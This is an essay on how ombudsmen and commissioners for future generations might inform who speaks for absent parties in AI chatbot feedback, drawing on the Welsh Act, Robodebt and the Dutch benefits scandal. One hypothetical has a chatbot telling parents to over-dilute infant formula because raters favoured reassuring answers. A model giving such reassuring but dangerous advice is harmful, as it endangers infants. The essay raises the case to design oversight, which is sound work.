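The Dutch National Ombudsman identified a problem at the tax authority early but could not get it fixed. Suspecting fraud, the authority had stopped the childcare benefits of families who used a particular childcare agency. In August 2017 the Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families, concluded that the authority had treated them far too harshly, and recommended compensation, which he had no power to order. The government agreed to compensate them only in late 2019, after journalists, members of parliament and an outside committee had taken up the case. The authority turned out to have wronged tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

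The affair is one reason Dutch governments now publish algorithm registers, public lists of the automated systems they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders could learn from one city's register. They chose Avola, software that applies welfare law to a person's details and advises a caseworker on whether that person qualifies for benefits. Eight people took part, including two from a municipal ombudsman's office, and most helped map who controls the system and who checks it. The researchers then used the maps to work out how the checks could fail.

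In one scenario, someone who has lost benefits complains to the ombudsman, who asks the city how its Avola software applies the law. The city sends its assessment of the software's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment mentions "legal tests" before the software went into use but doesn't describe them. The ombudsman therefore can't tell whether the software is applying the law correctly and may be unable to answer the complaint.

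Nobody observed this happening, and a study of one city with eight participants can't show how common it would be. But the researchers did read the thin document, and where it should have given an error rate, the city had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it." An enforceable right to see every document, as the Venice Commission recommends, would have helped in Australia, where officials were withholding documents, but not in the Dutch city, where nobody had written the information down.

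The ombudsman's staff also had doubts about the exercise. One said that their work was about "the human interest," and they cared more about how a decision affected someone than about how the software worked. That priority is sensible for a single complaint but less suited to finding an error that the software repeats in thousands of cases. De Troya and colleagues warn that a city that handles complaints one at a time may never notice such an error.

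### An ombudsman for AI feedback

Suppose a children's hospital treats several babies whose parents added extra water to their formula during a heat wave, after a chatbot told them to. Too much water can dangerously lower the sodium in a baby's blood. The babies can't complain, and their parents may be too ashamed to. The hospital could complain for them if an AI ombudsman followed the Venice Commission's principles, which let organizations file complaints. But the ombudsman would need a new law giving her authority over the chatbot's company, because the principles cover private companies only when they provide public services.

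Her first job would be to find out whether the chatbot often gives this advice. She could ask it about feeding a baby in hot weather many times, in different words. If it gives the bad advice in 1% of conversations, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If it gives the bad advice once in 1,000 conversations, the same 300 attempts would miss it 74% of the time. A million conversations at that rate would still produce a thousand dangerous answers. She would therefore need the company's records as well as her own tests.

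| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Conversations about feeding babies, with names removed | How often parents get the bad advice |
| Instructions to raters | Whether the company told raters to reward reassurance or to consider the baby's age |
| A sample of rated pairs | Which answer raters chose when one reassured the parent and the other warned of a danger |
| The constitution and the model's standing instructions | Whether any rule protects someone outside the conversation |
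| Test results and staff objections from before release | Whether the company already knew |

In light of Robodebt, she should demand these records by formal notice and have her own staff search for them. She should let the company correct factual errors in her draft, but keep a public record of every change it asks for. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar measure, a log of the Ombudsman's communications with any department under investigation. She would also have to require companies to keep the records, because otherwise a developer could avoid embarrassment by never writing down why it changed its instructions to raters.

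Suppose she finds that raters couldn't see the baby's age and chose the reassuring answer in 70% of the pairs. She could recommend that the company show raters the age, have pediatric nurses rate those pairs again, and add feeding questions to the tests that every new version must pass. Asking only for a correction to the current model would be a mistake, because the company might replace it before the investigation ends. Even Glenn's investigation, which was quick for a public inquiry, took about three months. New instructions and tests would apply to the next model too.

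The company could still refuse, as the Dutch government did for two years. If it had to publish its reasons, the hospital and the press could at least judge them. The ombudsman might also find that the complaint was wrong, perhaps because the chatbot had warned against extra water and the parents had misread the answer. An advocate for infants would struggle to reach that conclusion, or to persuade the company that she had reached it fairly.

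Some existing proposals cover part of this role. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the Australian government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. It also wanted departments to publish the rules and algorithms behind such decisions so that independent experts could examine them. This would cover government services, but not a parent's conversation with a private chatbot. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) includes an "investigator" among four possible roles for new public institutions that govern AI, and uses a possible European AI agency to illustrate each one. Either body could take on the job if a law gave it access to training records as well as the finished system.

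### People who don't complain

People affected by Robodebt at least knew that something had happened to them, because they got a letter demanding money, but few of them complained to the Ombudsman. The department sent debt notices under the automated scheme to 126,571 people in 2016, and the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about such debts in the three months from November. That is roughly one complaint for every 525 people, though the periods don't match exactly and many people must have complained to the department instead.

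An AI ombudsman would probably hear from a much smaller share, since people like the landlord's tenant may not know that a chatbot was involved. The Royal Commission wanted government websites to tell people when a decision is automated, and a similar notice on letters would help tenants, but not babies or hens. If the ombudsman chose her cases by the number of complaints, she would spend most of her time on users, who can already give feedback through a thumbs-down button.

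An AI ombudsman could partly address this by opening inquiries herself. She could set aside, say, a third of her budget for subjects that nobody has complained about, starting with those where many people are affected and few could ever object. She might test advice on infant feeding one year and advice on keeping hens the next. But having the power to open inquiries isn't enough. The Australian office used that power only after receiving many complaints, and AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) argues that the office's passive way of investigating left the victims dependent on the courts. A published schedule of inquiries would make it harder for an AI ombudsman to wait for a scandal before investigating.

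This works less well for people not yet born. In an inquiry, an ombudsman compares what an organization did with what it should have done. Robodebt broke Australia's social security law, and pediatricians can say how much water belongs in a baby's formula. Even an ombudsman for future generations, such as the one Hungary created, needs a standard like these. If neither the law nor a company's constitution sets out what the company owes to people born in 2060, she can read all its records and still not know whether it treated them badly.

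## What has Wales's Future Generations Commissioner achieved?

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to meet today's needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs, and to work toward seven goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal one. It applies to 55 bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd, Wales's parliament. The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for people not yet born, a role that has now existed for ten years.

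### What the commissioner can do

Section 18 of the Act makes the commissioner a "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs" who must encourage public bodies to think more about the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can advise them, carry out research and publish reports, but can't give them orders.

Suppose a council plans new schools with gas boilers, which are cheap to install but will need replacing later at much greater expense. The commissioner could advise against them. If the council ignored her, she could use her strongest power and open a review under section 20. The council would have to give her the information she asked for, unless another law prevented it, and she would publish a report with recommendations. Under section 22, the council would have to take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it had a good reason not to or chose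 another way to address the problem. It could therefore still keep the boilers, but it would have to publish its response and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

An AI company could adopt the same rule for its own stand-ins. If a stand-in for future people objected to how a chatbot answers questions about building on flood plains, the company would have to change the answers or publish its reasons for keeping them. The stand-in would then have more influence than a brief that raters may skip would give, but less than a veto would.

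The commissioner depends on the government she monitors. Ministers appoint her after consulting a Senedd committee. Under Schedule 2 to the Act, they decide how much funding her office gets, approve the number of staff, and can dismiss her during her seven-year term if they are satisfied that she is unfit or unwilling to do the job. The Venice Commission, by contrast, wants parliaments to choose ombudsmen and their budgets to be protected. The office is also small. It had 23 people in 2025, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Biodiversity and resilience of ecosystems report* (2025). In evidence quoted in the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the economist Calvin Jones put its funding at £1.6 million a year and the public sector it is supposed to guide at almost £30 billion.

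### The M4 relief road

Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, held the post from 2016 to 2023. Her best-known dispute was over the black route, a 14-mile motorway that the Welsh Government wanted to build to relieve frequent congestion on the M4 around Newport. Howe argued that the plan conflicted with the Act. The government told the public inquiry that her suggestions were "wholly unwarranted," as Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*.

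Howe and the ministers could both argue from the same Act, but it didn't settle their disagreement. One of its goals is a more prosperous Wales, and another is a resilient Wales, which includes healthy ecosystems. A motorway might help with the first and damage the second, and the Act doesn't specify how much of one goal a government may give up for another.

The inspector who ran the inquiry recommended building the road, but in June 2019 the new first minister, Mark Drakeford, decided against it. In the blog post *A U-turn too far*, Black (2026), a Liberal Democrat councillor, gives Drakeford's grounds as cost and the environment. Drakeford treated the cost as enough to stop the road by itself, and Howe can't claim much credit for that. He also gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had. Howe had wanted this, but wildlife groups had been asking for it too. The road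 might well have failed without her. She has a stronger claim to credit for making the government explain in public how a new motorway was consistent with its own law.

### What the office counts as success

Howe carried out the only two section 20 reviews of the office's first ten years. The first, in 2020, examined what public bodies buy and found that they concentrated on short-term cost and process. Wales247 describes some good practice, including a primary school set to be the first in Wales with net zero carbon emissions. But builders told the review that clients often still asked for "old new schools."

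The second review, in 2022, examined the Welsh Government itself. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 review* describes more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, officials and others, and says the first minister was committed to working with the commissioner. The process was friendlier than the motorway inquiry. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee that it was unclear whether section 20 reviews had led to any change.

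Derek Walker, who succeeded Howe in March 2023, reports much more activity. In the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Year of Impact, Powering Change*, a summary of his annual report for 2025–26, he writes that his team gave expert advice on 492 occasions. This is about nine times for each public body, if all of it went to them. He also lists results that followed his 2025 report, which made 50 recommendations:

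- Public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half of the recommendations.
- Every Public Services Board, a local partnership of councils, health boards and other services, is assessing the risks of climate change. Only half were doing so before.
- The number of public bodies accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, has risen by 38%.
- Thirty-two public bodies have promised to work out how much they spend on preventing problems.

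The change in the climate assessments is large enough that the report probably contributed to it. But Walker gives no comparison with similar bodies that didn't get his advice, and some of these things might have happened anyway. Acceptance is also a weak measure, as the Australian Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt showed. The Senedd committee picked out five of the 50 recommendations as particularly important and printed the Welsh Government's replies:

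| What Walker recommended | What the Welsh Government replied |
|---|---|
| Review the Act, with a public dialogue | It would consider this "positively for the future" |
| Simplify the partnerships between public bodies | Accepted in principle |
| Set aside a growing sum for prevention | Rejected |
| Set budgets earlier and for several years at a time | Accepted in principle |
| Have public bodies map their spending on prevention and invest more in it | Accepted in principle, but it would not require one method |

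The rejected recommendation would have committed the government to spending money in a particular way. Ministers reasonably objected that setting money aside for one purpose makes it harder for councils and hospitals to manage their own budgets. Still, a tally of recommendations is a poor measure of how much future people gained, because it counts a new training course the same as a protected budget.

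The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a message from Ameerah, an invented ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks today's decision-makers for clean air and tells them, "you made life better for me." Ameerah may help officials imagine someone who will live with their decisions. But she is the Commissioner's own portrait, in Saward's sense, of the people he represents, and he has her congratulate him, when a real child in 2050 might have complaints.

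Walker could get better evidence by staggering his advice. For example, he could send a new recommendation to 20 of 40 public bodies, chosen at random, and to the other 20 a year later. Comparing the two groups after the first year would show the recommendation's effect, although the comparison would be less reliable if the bodies talked to one another.

### The auditor's verdict and the Senedd's

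The Auditor General for Wales must examine every public body covered by the Act at least once between Senedd elections. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) reports that the Act was changing conversations, longer-term plans and some daily decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended." Some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought.

Public bodies must set objectives for meeting the Act's goals. Most had put these into their main corporate strategies, but some hadn't reviewed theirs for some time, and the auditors wondered whether the documents had "sat on the shelf," a particular concern with health bodies. In 2022 some people at four new regional bodies seemed unaware that the Act applied to them, and only two of the four published objectives by the legal deadline. Among the bodies that took the work seriously, Neath Port Talbot Council collected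 1,694 survey responses, including some from children, then went back to residents with a draft.

Conditions in Wales can't show whether the Act works. In August 2020, 3,577 homeless people were living in temporary accommodation, and by January 2025 the number had more than tripled, to 11,203. But the Act's first decade also included Brexit, a pandemic and high inflation, and nobody knows what the number would have been without the Act.

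The Senedd committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 after taking evidence for eight months. It found that implementation of the Act had been too slow and that progress was mixed. The Senedd's announcement of the report, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), has a harsher title than the findings support. The committee also described good practice and thought ten years was a short time for one law to change a whole public sector. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals, though he thought public bodies were getting better at applying the Act.

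An earlier committee had already blamed slow progress on inconsistent leadership and slow cultural change, according to the Senedd's *“We must all do better” to support Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2021). The Auditor General called for a review of the Act in 2020 and had to repeat the call in 2025.

Nearly 350 members of the public took part in the committee's engagement work. Few knew much about the Act, and many felt that public bodies ignored their views. The committee thanked the children and young people in its focus groups for "representing the views and frustrations of future generations." That description is generous, because these children were already alive and could say what they wanted, and their grandchildren may want something else.

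The committee was most critical of how the government funds section 20 reviews, which cost more than the office's ordinary work. The office used to save money in quiet years to pay for them, but a change in accounting rules means it can no longer hold reserves. Walker now has to ask ministers for any extra money he needs to investigate them. The committee called this unacceptable and asked the government to fix it. It also recommended that the next government consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, with the change in place by early 2029, in time for Walker's successor.

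### Encouragement or enforcement

The committee also recommended that the government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. Several environmental groups told the committee that nobody had yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. One group mentioned failed attempts to stop fast-food outlets.

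Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thought courts could already enforce some of the Act's duties, mostly procedural ones. A court might be able to ask whether a council had considered the long term before approving a takeaway near a school. It would be much less likely to decide whether the council had given enough weight to the health of children born in 2040.

People who prefer encouragement argue that a public body worried about a lawsuit will ask what the law requires and do no more. Under the present system, a hospital manager can tell the commissioner that long-term planning is going badly and ask for help. The manager might be less frank with someone who could take her employer to court. Some supporters of this view, such as Public Health Wales and the Vale of Glamorgan Council, would themselves be open to legal challenge. But Howe, the Auditor General and Jane Davidson,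 a former minister who helped create the Act, also agreed with it. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible at the time, said that the government had deliberately chosen not to give people legally enforceable rights and saw no need for more enforcement.

Howe's experience complicates this argument. She told the committee that threatening a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act. American electricity companies also seem to have put off asking for higher rates when they expected an advocate to fight them. Encouragement may work better when it is backed by a threat. Howe therefore wanted one new legal power, to go to court when a public body failed to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review.

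Her proposal seems more sensible than either leaving the Act alone or letting the commissioner challenge any decision. A manager could still ask for help without fearing a lawsuit, and a public body would go through a section 20 review before anyone could take it to court. But the power would be of little use until the office could afford more of these reviews. Nobody has directly compared encouragement with enforcement, and the committee found opinion fairly evenly divided, so it chose mostly on the strength of the arguments.

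### A new government

In May 2026 an election ended Labour's long period in charge of the Welsh Government, and Rhun ap Iorwerth of Plaid Cymru became first minister. In *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026), Walker urged the new ministers to think about the next 100 years instead of their first 100 days.

In July Walker announced his first section 20 review, Project Ynni, named after the Welsh word for energy. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) describes its aim as finding out how ministers and public bodies could move to renewable energy faster and give communities more of the benefits. He asked the public and interested organizations for ideas over the summer and planned to announce the exact focus in October. The subject suits his powers because the Welsh Government already has renewable energy targets that it is likely to miss. He can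 show that ministers are falling short of their own plans without having to guess what people in 2060 would want.

The M4 dispute also returned. On October 6, ahead of a government announcement about the motorway, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). That afternoon, ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport (Nation.Cymru, 2026, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*). Ames (2026), in *In search of the least best solution*, quotes a BBC report that the options could include a new motorway or wider tunnels. He adds that the review behind the plan left out tolls and other charges for drivers because the government wasn't pursuing them.

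The government has ruled out the black route, so Walker hasn't lost the argument completely. But Labour, whose first minister cancelled the road in 2019, now wants an amended version of it. Two weeks after the announcement, the party asked the Senedd to call for work on a relief road to begin. Mansfield (2026), in *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road*, reports objections that the old financial and environmental problems remain. People who oppose a motorway on behalf of future generations have to win every time a government reconsiders it, because a motorway, once built, will probably still be there in 2060.

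Walker's next request, in November, was for a pause in approving new AI data centers in Wales until there were national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He was concerned about the buildings and their effects on Wales, not about how AI companies train their models. *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) reported on December 4 that the charity CPRW was backing the call and wanted approvals to stop until someone had assessed the centers' combined environmental impact. The Welsh Government had not announced a pause by then, and neither the Act nor Walker's office can make ministers grant one. In September, before Walker made his request, Labour's Andy Burnham had told one of the party's MPs that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" and that data centers could attract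 investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

### Israel and Hungary

Two other countries gave their representatives of future people more power, and neither office lasted in its original form. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills in most areas outside defense and foreign policy. Committees had to give him time to prepare his opinion, so he could delay bills. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't replace him, and it later repealed the law that created the commission. Some members objected to the cost and to his interference in their work. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, two academics who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, blamed the commission's end on its considerable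 powers, including its power to delay legislation.

Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints about the environment and commented on draft laws. He could also call on anyone illegally damaging the environment to stop, and go to court if they refused. A new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office at the start of 2012. The representative of future generations became a deputy to the general ombudsman, with much less power to act alone.

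| Office | Strongest powers | Time as a separate office | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Demand information; delay bills | About five years | The Knesset appointed no successor |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Investigate complaints; go to court over environmental damage | Under four years | Parliament made the role a deputy's post |
| Wales's commissioner | Demand information in a review; require a published response | Ten years so far | Still in place |

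This fits the idea that governments get rid of stronger offices sooner, but there are only three cases. Even if strength made no difference to survival, the weakest office would have a one-in-three chance of lasting longest.

Political change may also explain why the Hungarian and Israeli offices ended. Hungary's governing party had won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and was rewriting the whole constitution. The ombudsmen for data protection and minorities lost their separate offices in the same reform, so Fülöp's powers may have had little to do with the loss of his. Israel had just elected a new Knesset when Shoham's term ended. The Welsh office spent its first ten years under governments led by the party that had created it. It has lasted longer than the other two, but it didn't face a similar political change until May 2026.

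Some powerful advocates have survived for decades, including the consumer advocates in American electricity hearings. A governor who abolished a consumer advocate might lose the votes of people who pay electricity bills, but people born in 2060 can't vote against a politician who abolishes their advocate today.

It may also matter whom the power is used against. Shoham delayed the work of legislators who could end his job. If Wales's commissioner could take a local council to court, the council would be annoyed but couldn't abolish her office. Taking Welsh ministers to court would be riskier for her. An AI company's stand-in who could delay every new model would be in Shoham's position, unless someone outside the company guaranteed her job.

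Moving the Welsh commissioner's appointment and funding to the Senedd would therefore help, but perhaps less than the committee hopes. It would stop ministers from quietly underfunding a review. But Israel's commission and Hungary's ombudsman both belonged to their parliaments, which ended them.

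## Who should choose the stand-ins, and for whom?

Lawmakers in Wales, Israel and Hungary knew whom their new offices were for. An AI company would first have to decide whom its stand-ins should represent, because it can't appoint one for everyone its chatbot might affect. The chatbot answers questions about rent, poultry, medicine and divorce, so its answers could affect almost anyone.

### Everyone affected

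One obvious rule, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that everyone a decision affects should have some influence over it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law and credit the modern version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw some awkward consequences. For example, a friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

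Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, takes the principle much further. Most countries give the vote to people who share a territory or a history, and such people usually affect one another. If that is why they should vote together, Goodin argues, the electorate should consist of everyone whose interests are at stake, wherever they live. It can't be limited to the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since almost anything could come up for a decision, he concludes that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere."

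An AI company would face the same circular problem. It can't tell whose stand-ins should help train the model until it knows what the model will say. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot what to do with an empty field. The answer could affect hens, if it suggests keeping them, or future residents, if it suggests building houses. The company would have to consider everyone whom any plausible answer could affect, both for this question and for the different ones other users will ask.

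Goodin didn't expect anyone to hold such votes, so he suggested international rules that would let outsiders claim compensation for harm instead. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) adds that even in an ideal world where anyone could have a vote, there would be limits on what people could vote about. Feedback on chatbots needs a similar limit. If a woman asks a chatbot to help with a letter ending her marriage, the letter will affect her husband deeply, but he has no claim to a say in whether she leaves. A stand-in for spouses could reasonably object to threats or lies in the letter, but shouldn't rate it lower because it ends the marriage.

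*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of determining who should belong to a group of voters. It also points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them. Applied strictly, the principle would stop most of today's raters from judging a landlord's letter, because they are neither the landlord nor the tenant.

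A weaker version of the principle seems more useful. Fung and Gray describe treating it as a tripwire. If a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, although the remedy may not be a vote. They also count passive influence, such as a rule that decision makers must review how their choices affect outsiders. A company could therefore be obliged to consider an absent party's interests without having to appoint a stand-in.

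### Where to draw the line

A company might reserve stand-ins for groups that face serious harm, for large groups, or for groups that nobody can ask. These tests give different answers:

| Absent party | Harm at stake | Size of group | Can the company ask them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies whose parents ask about medicine | Death or lasting injury | Large | No |
| Children with a rare disease that prevents speech | Death or lasting injury | Very small | No |
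| Hens in a crowded shed | Months of suffering | Very large | No |
| Tenants who receive demands for rent | Loss of a home | Large | Yes |
| Guests at parties that a chatbot helped to plan | A dull evening | Large | Yes |

The size of a group makes more sense as a guide to where a company should start and how much it should spend than as a requirement for getting a stand-in. A size requirement would leave out children with a rare disease, whose parents may rely on a chatbot more than most because few doctors know the condition.

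Severity is a better test, but its results depend on how one defines severity. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases inclusion on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A tenant about to lose her home would qualify, but a party guest would not. A toddler probably qualifies through self-development. Whether a hen has either interest is much less clear, though a test based on suffering would include her. The choice of definition could therefore decide whether hens are included before anyone has spoken for them. To reduce this risk, a company could let outside organizations propose absent parties, and could publish its reasons for rejecting any of them.

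The kind of help a group needs depends on whether its members can give feedback themselves. Tenants can, so even though they face serious harm, the company should usually just ask a sample of them, unless speaking would put them at risk.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that the principle doesn't require us to include people who will live several generations from now, because we can't affect them. Philosophers often defend such claims with the non-identity problem. A decision about where to build a town changes who meets whom, and so which children they have. Nobody alive in 2200 could complain that a different decision would have made her better off, because under that decision she would never have existed.

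This wouldn't justify ignoring everyone born after today. Tännsjö sets aside our close descendants, whom ordinary concern for family already covers. Many people born in 2060 will be the grandchildren of people alive now. A company can also see that building a house on a flood plain is a bad idea without knowing who will live there.

### How much should future people count?

Suppose a company counted everyone equally and let one trustee vote for everybody not yet born. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, and roughly 130 million are born each year. At that rate, the people born in the next 64 years will outnumber everyone alive today. If the trustee voted for everyone born in the next 1,000 years, she would have 94% of the votes. She could decide every question alone, including how a landlord should word a letter next week.

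One response, which Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*, is to make a person's voting weight proportional to how much a decision affects her compared with others. That would solve the problem for the landlord's letter, which hardly matters to anyone born in 2500. It would help less with questions about energy or land. If the average person in the trustee's group had only a tenth as much at stake as a living person, the trustee would still have 61% of the voting weight.

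Angell and Huseby also discuss a rule from Goodin and Tanasoca, which gives everyone the same total voting power and lets each person divide it among decisions. Future people would still have most of the total voting power. But a company could instead give each stand-in an equal budget, perhaps 1,000 points a year, to use on the kinds of question they cared about most. The trustee for infants would presumably use hers on medicine rather than rent. Because budgets would not depend on how many people each stand-in represents, a trustee for a small group would have more influence per person.

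A trustee with 94% of the votes would also be dangerous because of her mistakes. When millions of people vote for themselves, some of their errors cancel out, but if she misjudges what future people need, the same error affects all 130 billion votes she casts for them.

Jane Mansbridge suggested in a 1999 article, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, that a group needs seats in proportion to its size when members vote for their own interests, but not when they deliberate to find the best answer together. In deliberation, a good argument doesn't improve because more people repeat it, although a group may still need several representatives to express its different views and make sure that others listen. A few seats could therefore be enough for advocates of future people. The living would still make the decision and might favor themselves, but they would have heard the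 case against doing so.

### Counting the same interest twice

Many raters already care about babies and tenants, so adding a trustee's ratings may count some interests twice. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described this problem in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He called a preference personal if it concerns what someone gets for herself, and external if it concerns what other people get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theater. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and from theirs.

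The same thing could happen with a parent's question. In this invented example, a higher score is better:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the parent alone | 8 | 3 |
| Worth to the child | 4 | 8 |
| Total, counting each once | 12 | 11 |
| Parent's rating, which includes half the child's score | 10 | 7 |
| Parent's rating plus the trustee's score for the child | 14 | 15 |

Answer A scores higher than answer B if the parent and child each count once. But the parent's rating already includes the child's interests at half weight, so adding the trustee's score makes the child count one and a half times, and B scores higher.

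Perhaps the child should count more than the parent. A company that believes this should say so and choose the weight deliberately, because otherwise the weight depends on how kind its raters happen to be. One could also argue that part of a father's concern for his daughter is about his own life, because his happiness depends on hers.

It would be a mistake for companies to ask raters to think only of themselves, because some absent parties will never have a stand-in, and raters' concern may be all the protection they get. In OpenAI's *CoVal* data, for example, ordinary participants looked out for the women whom a manager wanted to avoid hiring. A better instruction would ask raters to set aside only the interests that a trustee is rating separately, although people may find that hard.

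Dworkin was also worried about hostile preferences. A rater who dislikes tenants may prefer a letter because it is harsh. The tenant then counts for less than one person, even after a trustee adds a score on her behalf. The company shouldn't assume that raters are kind or hostile. It could measure their concern for the absent party by asking them to compare answers that serve the user equally well and differ only in how they affect that party.

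### Can an unelected stand-in be legitimate?

Future generations can't elect the advocate who speaks for them. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, argue that this matters less for an ombudsman because she can't punish anyone or force anyone to act. Parliaments are more likely to accept such an office, and it fits several theories of democratic legitimacy. They add that ombudsmen in other fields have sometimes made a political difference without these powers. FDSD's *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015) defends such offices as a remedy for democracies' tendency to favor the short term.

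One objection is that their defense depends on keeping the ombudsman weak. If she could block laws, she might protect future people better, but she would also be overruling politicians elected by living people. Hungary's ombudsman could go to court, so the defense doesn't fully cover him. In the benefits affair, the Dutch government resisted for two years an ombudsman who could only make recommendations.

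The philosopher Axel Gosseries raises a different objection, that future people can't authorize anything decided today. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, replies that someone can sometimes represent others legitimately without their authorization. He also argues that democratic legitimacy is an issue only where some people have actual authority over others, and that the living are unlikely ever to have such authority over people not yet born.

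If Beckman is right, an advocate for future people doesn't need their permission, but she also can't claim that they have a democratic right to a representative. Like the toddlers' stand-in, she would offer evidence without claiming authority.

Users don't elect an AI company's managers the way voters elect a parliament, so a stand-in who can veto letters about housing takes power from the managers without overruling any voters. Users have a stronger complaint than the managers, because they may get a less useful letter on account of someone they never chose. A law setting out the stand-in's powers would partly answer that complaint, since users could vote for politicians who would change the law.

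### Ways to choose

Conitzer and colleagues suggest using research on elections and citizens' assemblies to choose who gives feedback. A company could draw a random sample of tenants and adjust it to match tenants as a whole. It could also hold an election under a proportional voting rule. If a fifth of tenants lived in public housing and voted together, they would get about two of ten seats, while a winner-take-all system might give them none. Or tenants could delegate their say to someone they trust, who could pass it on to someone else.

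None of this is possible for babies or hens. The table compares these methods with some that don't need the absent party to do anything.

| Method | Must the absent party exist and answer? | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer appoints someone | No | Speed | The company picks somebody agreeable |
| A court or legislature appoints someone | No | Independence from the company | It needs a law, and politicians may lose interest |
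| The absent party elects someone | Yes | A claim to authority | Few people vote |
| Members of the absent party delegate | Yes | People choose someone they trust | A few well-known delegates collect most of the power |
| A lottery within the absent party | Yes | A fair cross-section | Members may know little about AI |
| A lottery among other adults | No | Nobody can pick a favorite | Members may know little about the absent party |
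| Qualified organizations nominate someone | No | Relevant knowledge | The organization has its own agenda |

Parents could elect a representative for babies, but parents are often the users whose interests conflict with the baby's. Choosing the representative by lottery from all adults avoids that. Green House's *Guardians of the Future* proposes that Britain choose a body of Guardians of Future Generations the way it chooses jurors, to keep the body independent of political parties. Jurors can judge a case without special knowledge because lawyers and witnesses supply it. Guardians chosen by lottery would need similar help, so a lottery is a better way to choose a panel that decides between advocates than to choose the advocates themselves.

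The more a company knows about the candidates, the more it matters who picks. Suppose ten qualified people are willing to speak for infants. On average they would side with the company in half of all disputes, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between candidates. If the company knows their views and picks the most agreeable, that person will side with it about 73% of the time, assuming the candidates' views follow a bell curve. Someone chosen by lottery from the ten would side with it 50% of the time on average. Checking credentials wouldn't reveal whether the company had picked a favorable candidate, because all ten might be honest and well qualified.

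### When a company nominates its opponent

American bankruptcy courts have dealt with this problem in cases about asbestos, which can take decades to make people ill. When an asbestos company goes bankrupt, it has to divide its money between people who are already sick and people who don't yet know they will be. The sick want quick payments and have little reason to care whether the money runs out later. Future claimants want strict checks against fraud and overpayment, so that there is money left for them.

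Since 1994, section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code has let a bankrupt company facing asbestos claims put money into a trust for current and future claimants. In return, a court bars them from suing the company, so they must claim from the trust instead. But the court must first appoint a legal representative to protect future claimants. The representative negotiates over the bankruptcy plan and can object to terms that treat them unfairly. The law doesn't specify how the court should choose the representative, and by custom the bankrupt company has proposed someone.

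The U.S. Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, came to distrust this custom. It first objected to a company's candidate in the Duro Dyne case, according to the department's *U.S. Trustee Program Files Objection*. The objection failed. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that, on appeal, a judge held that a company may nominate the representative and noted that the law doesn't specify how many candidates a court must consider.

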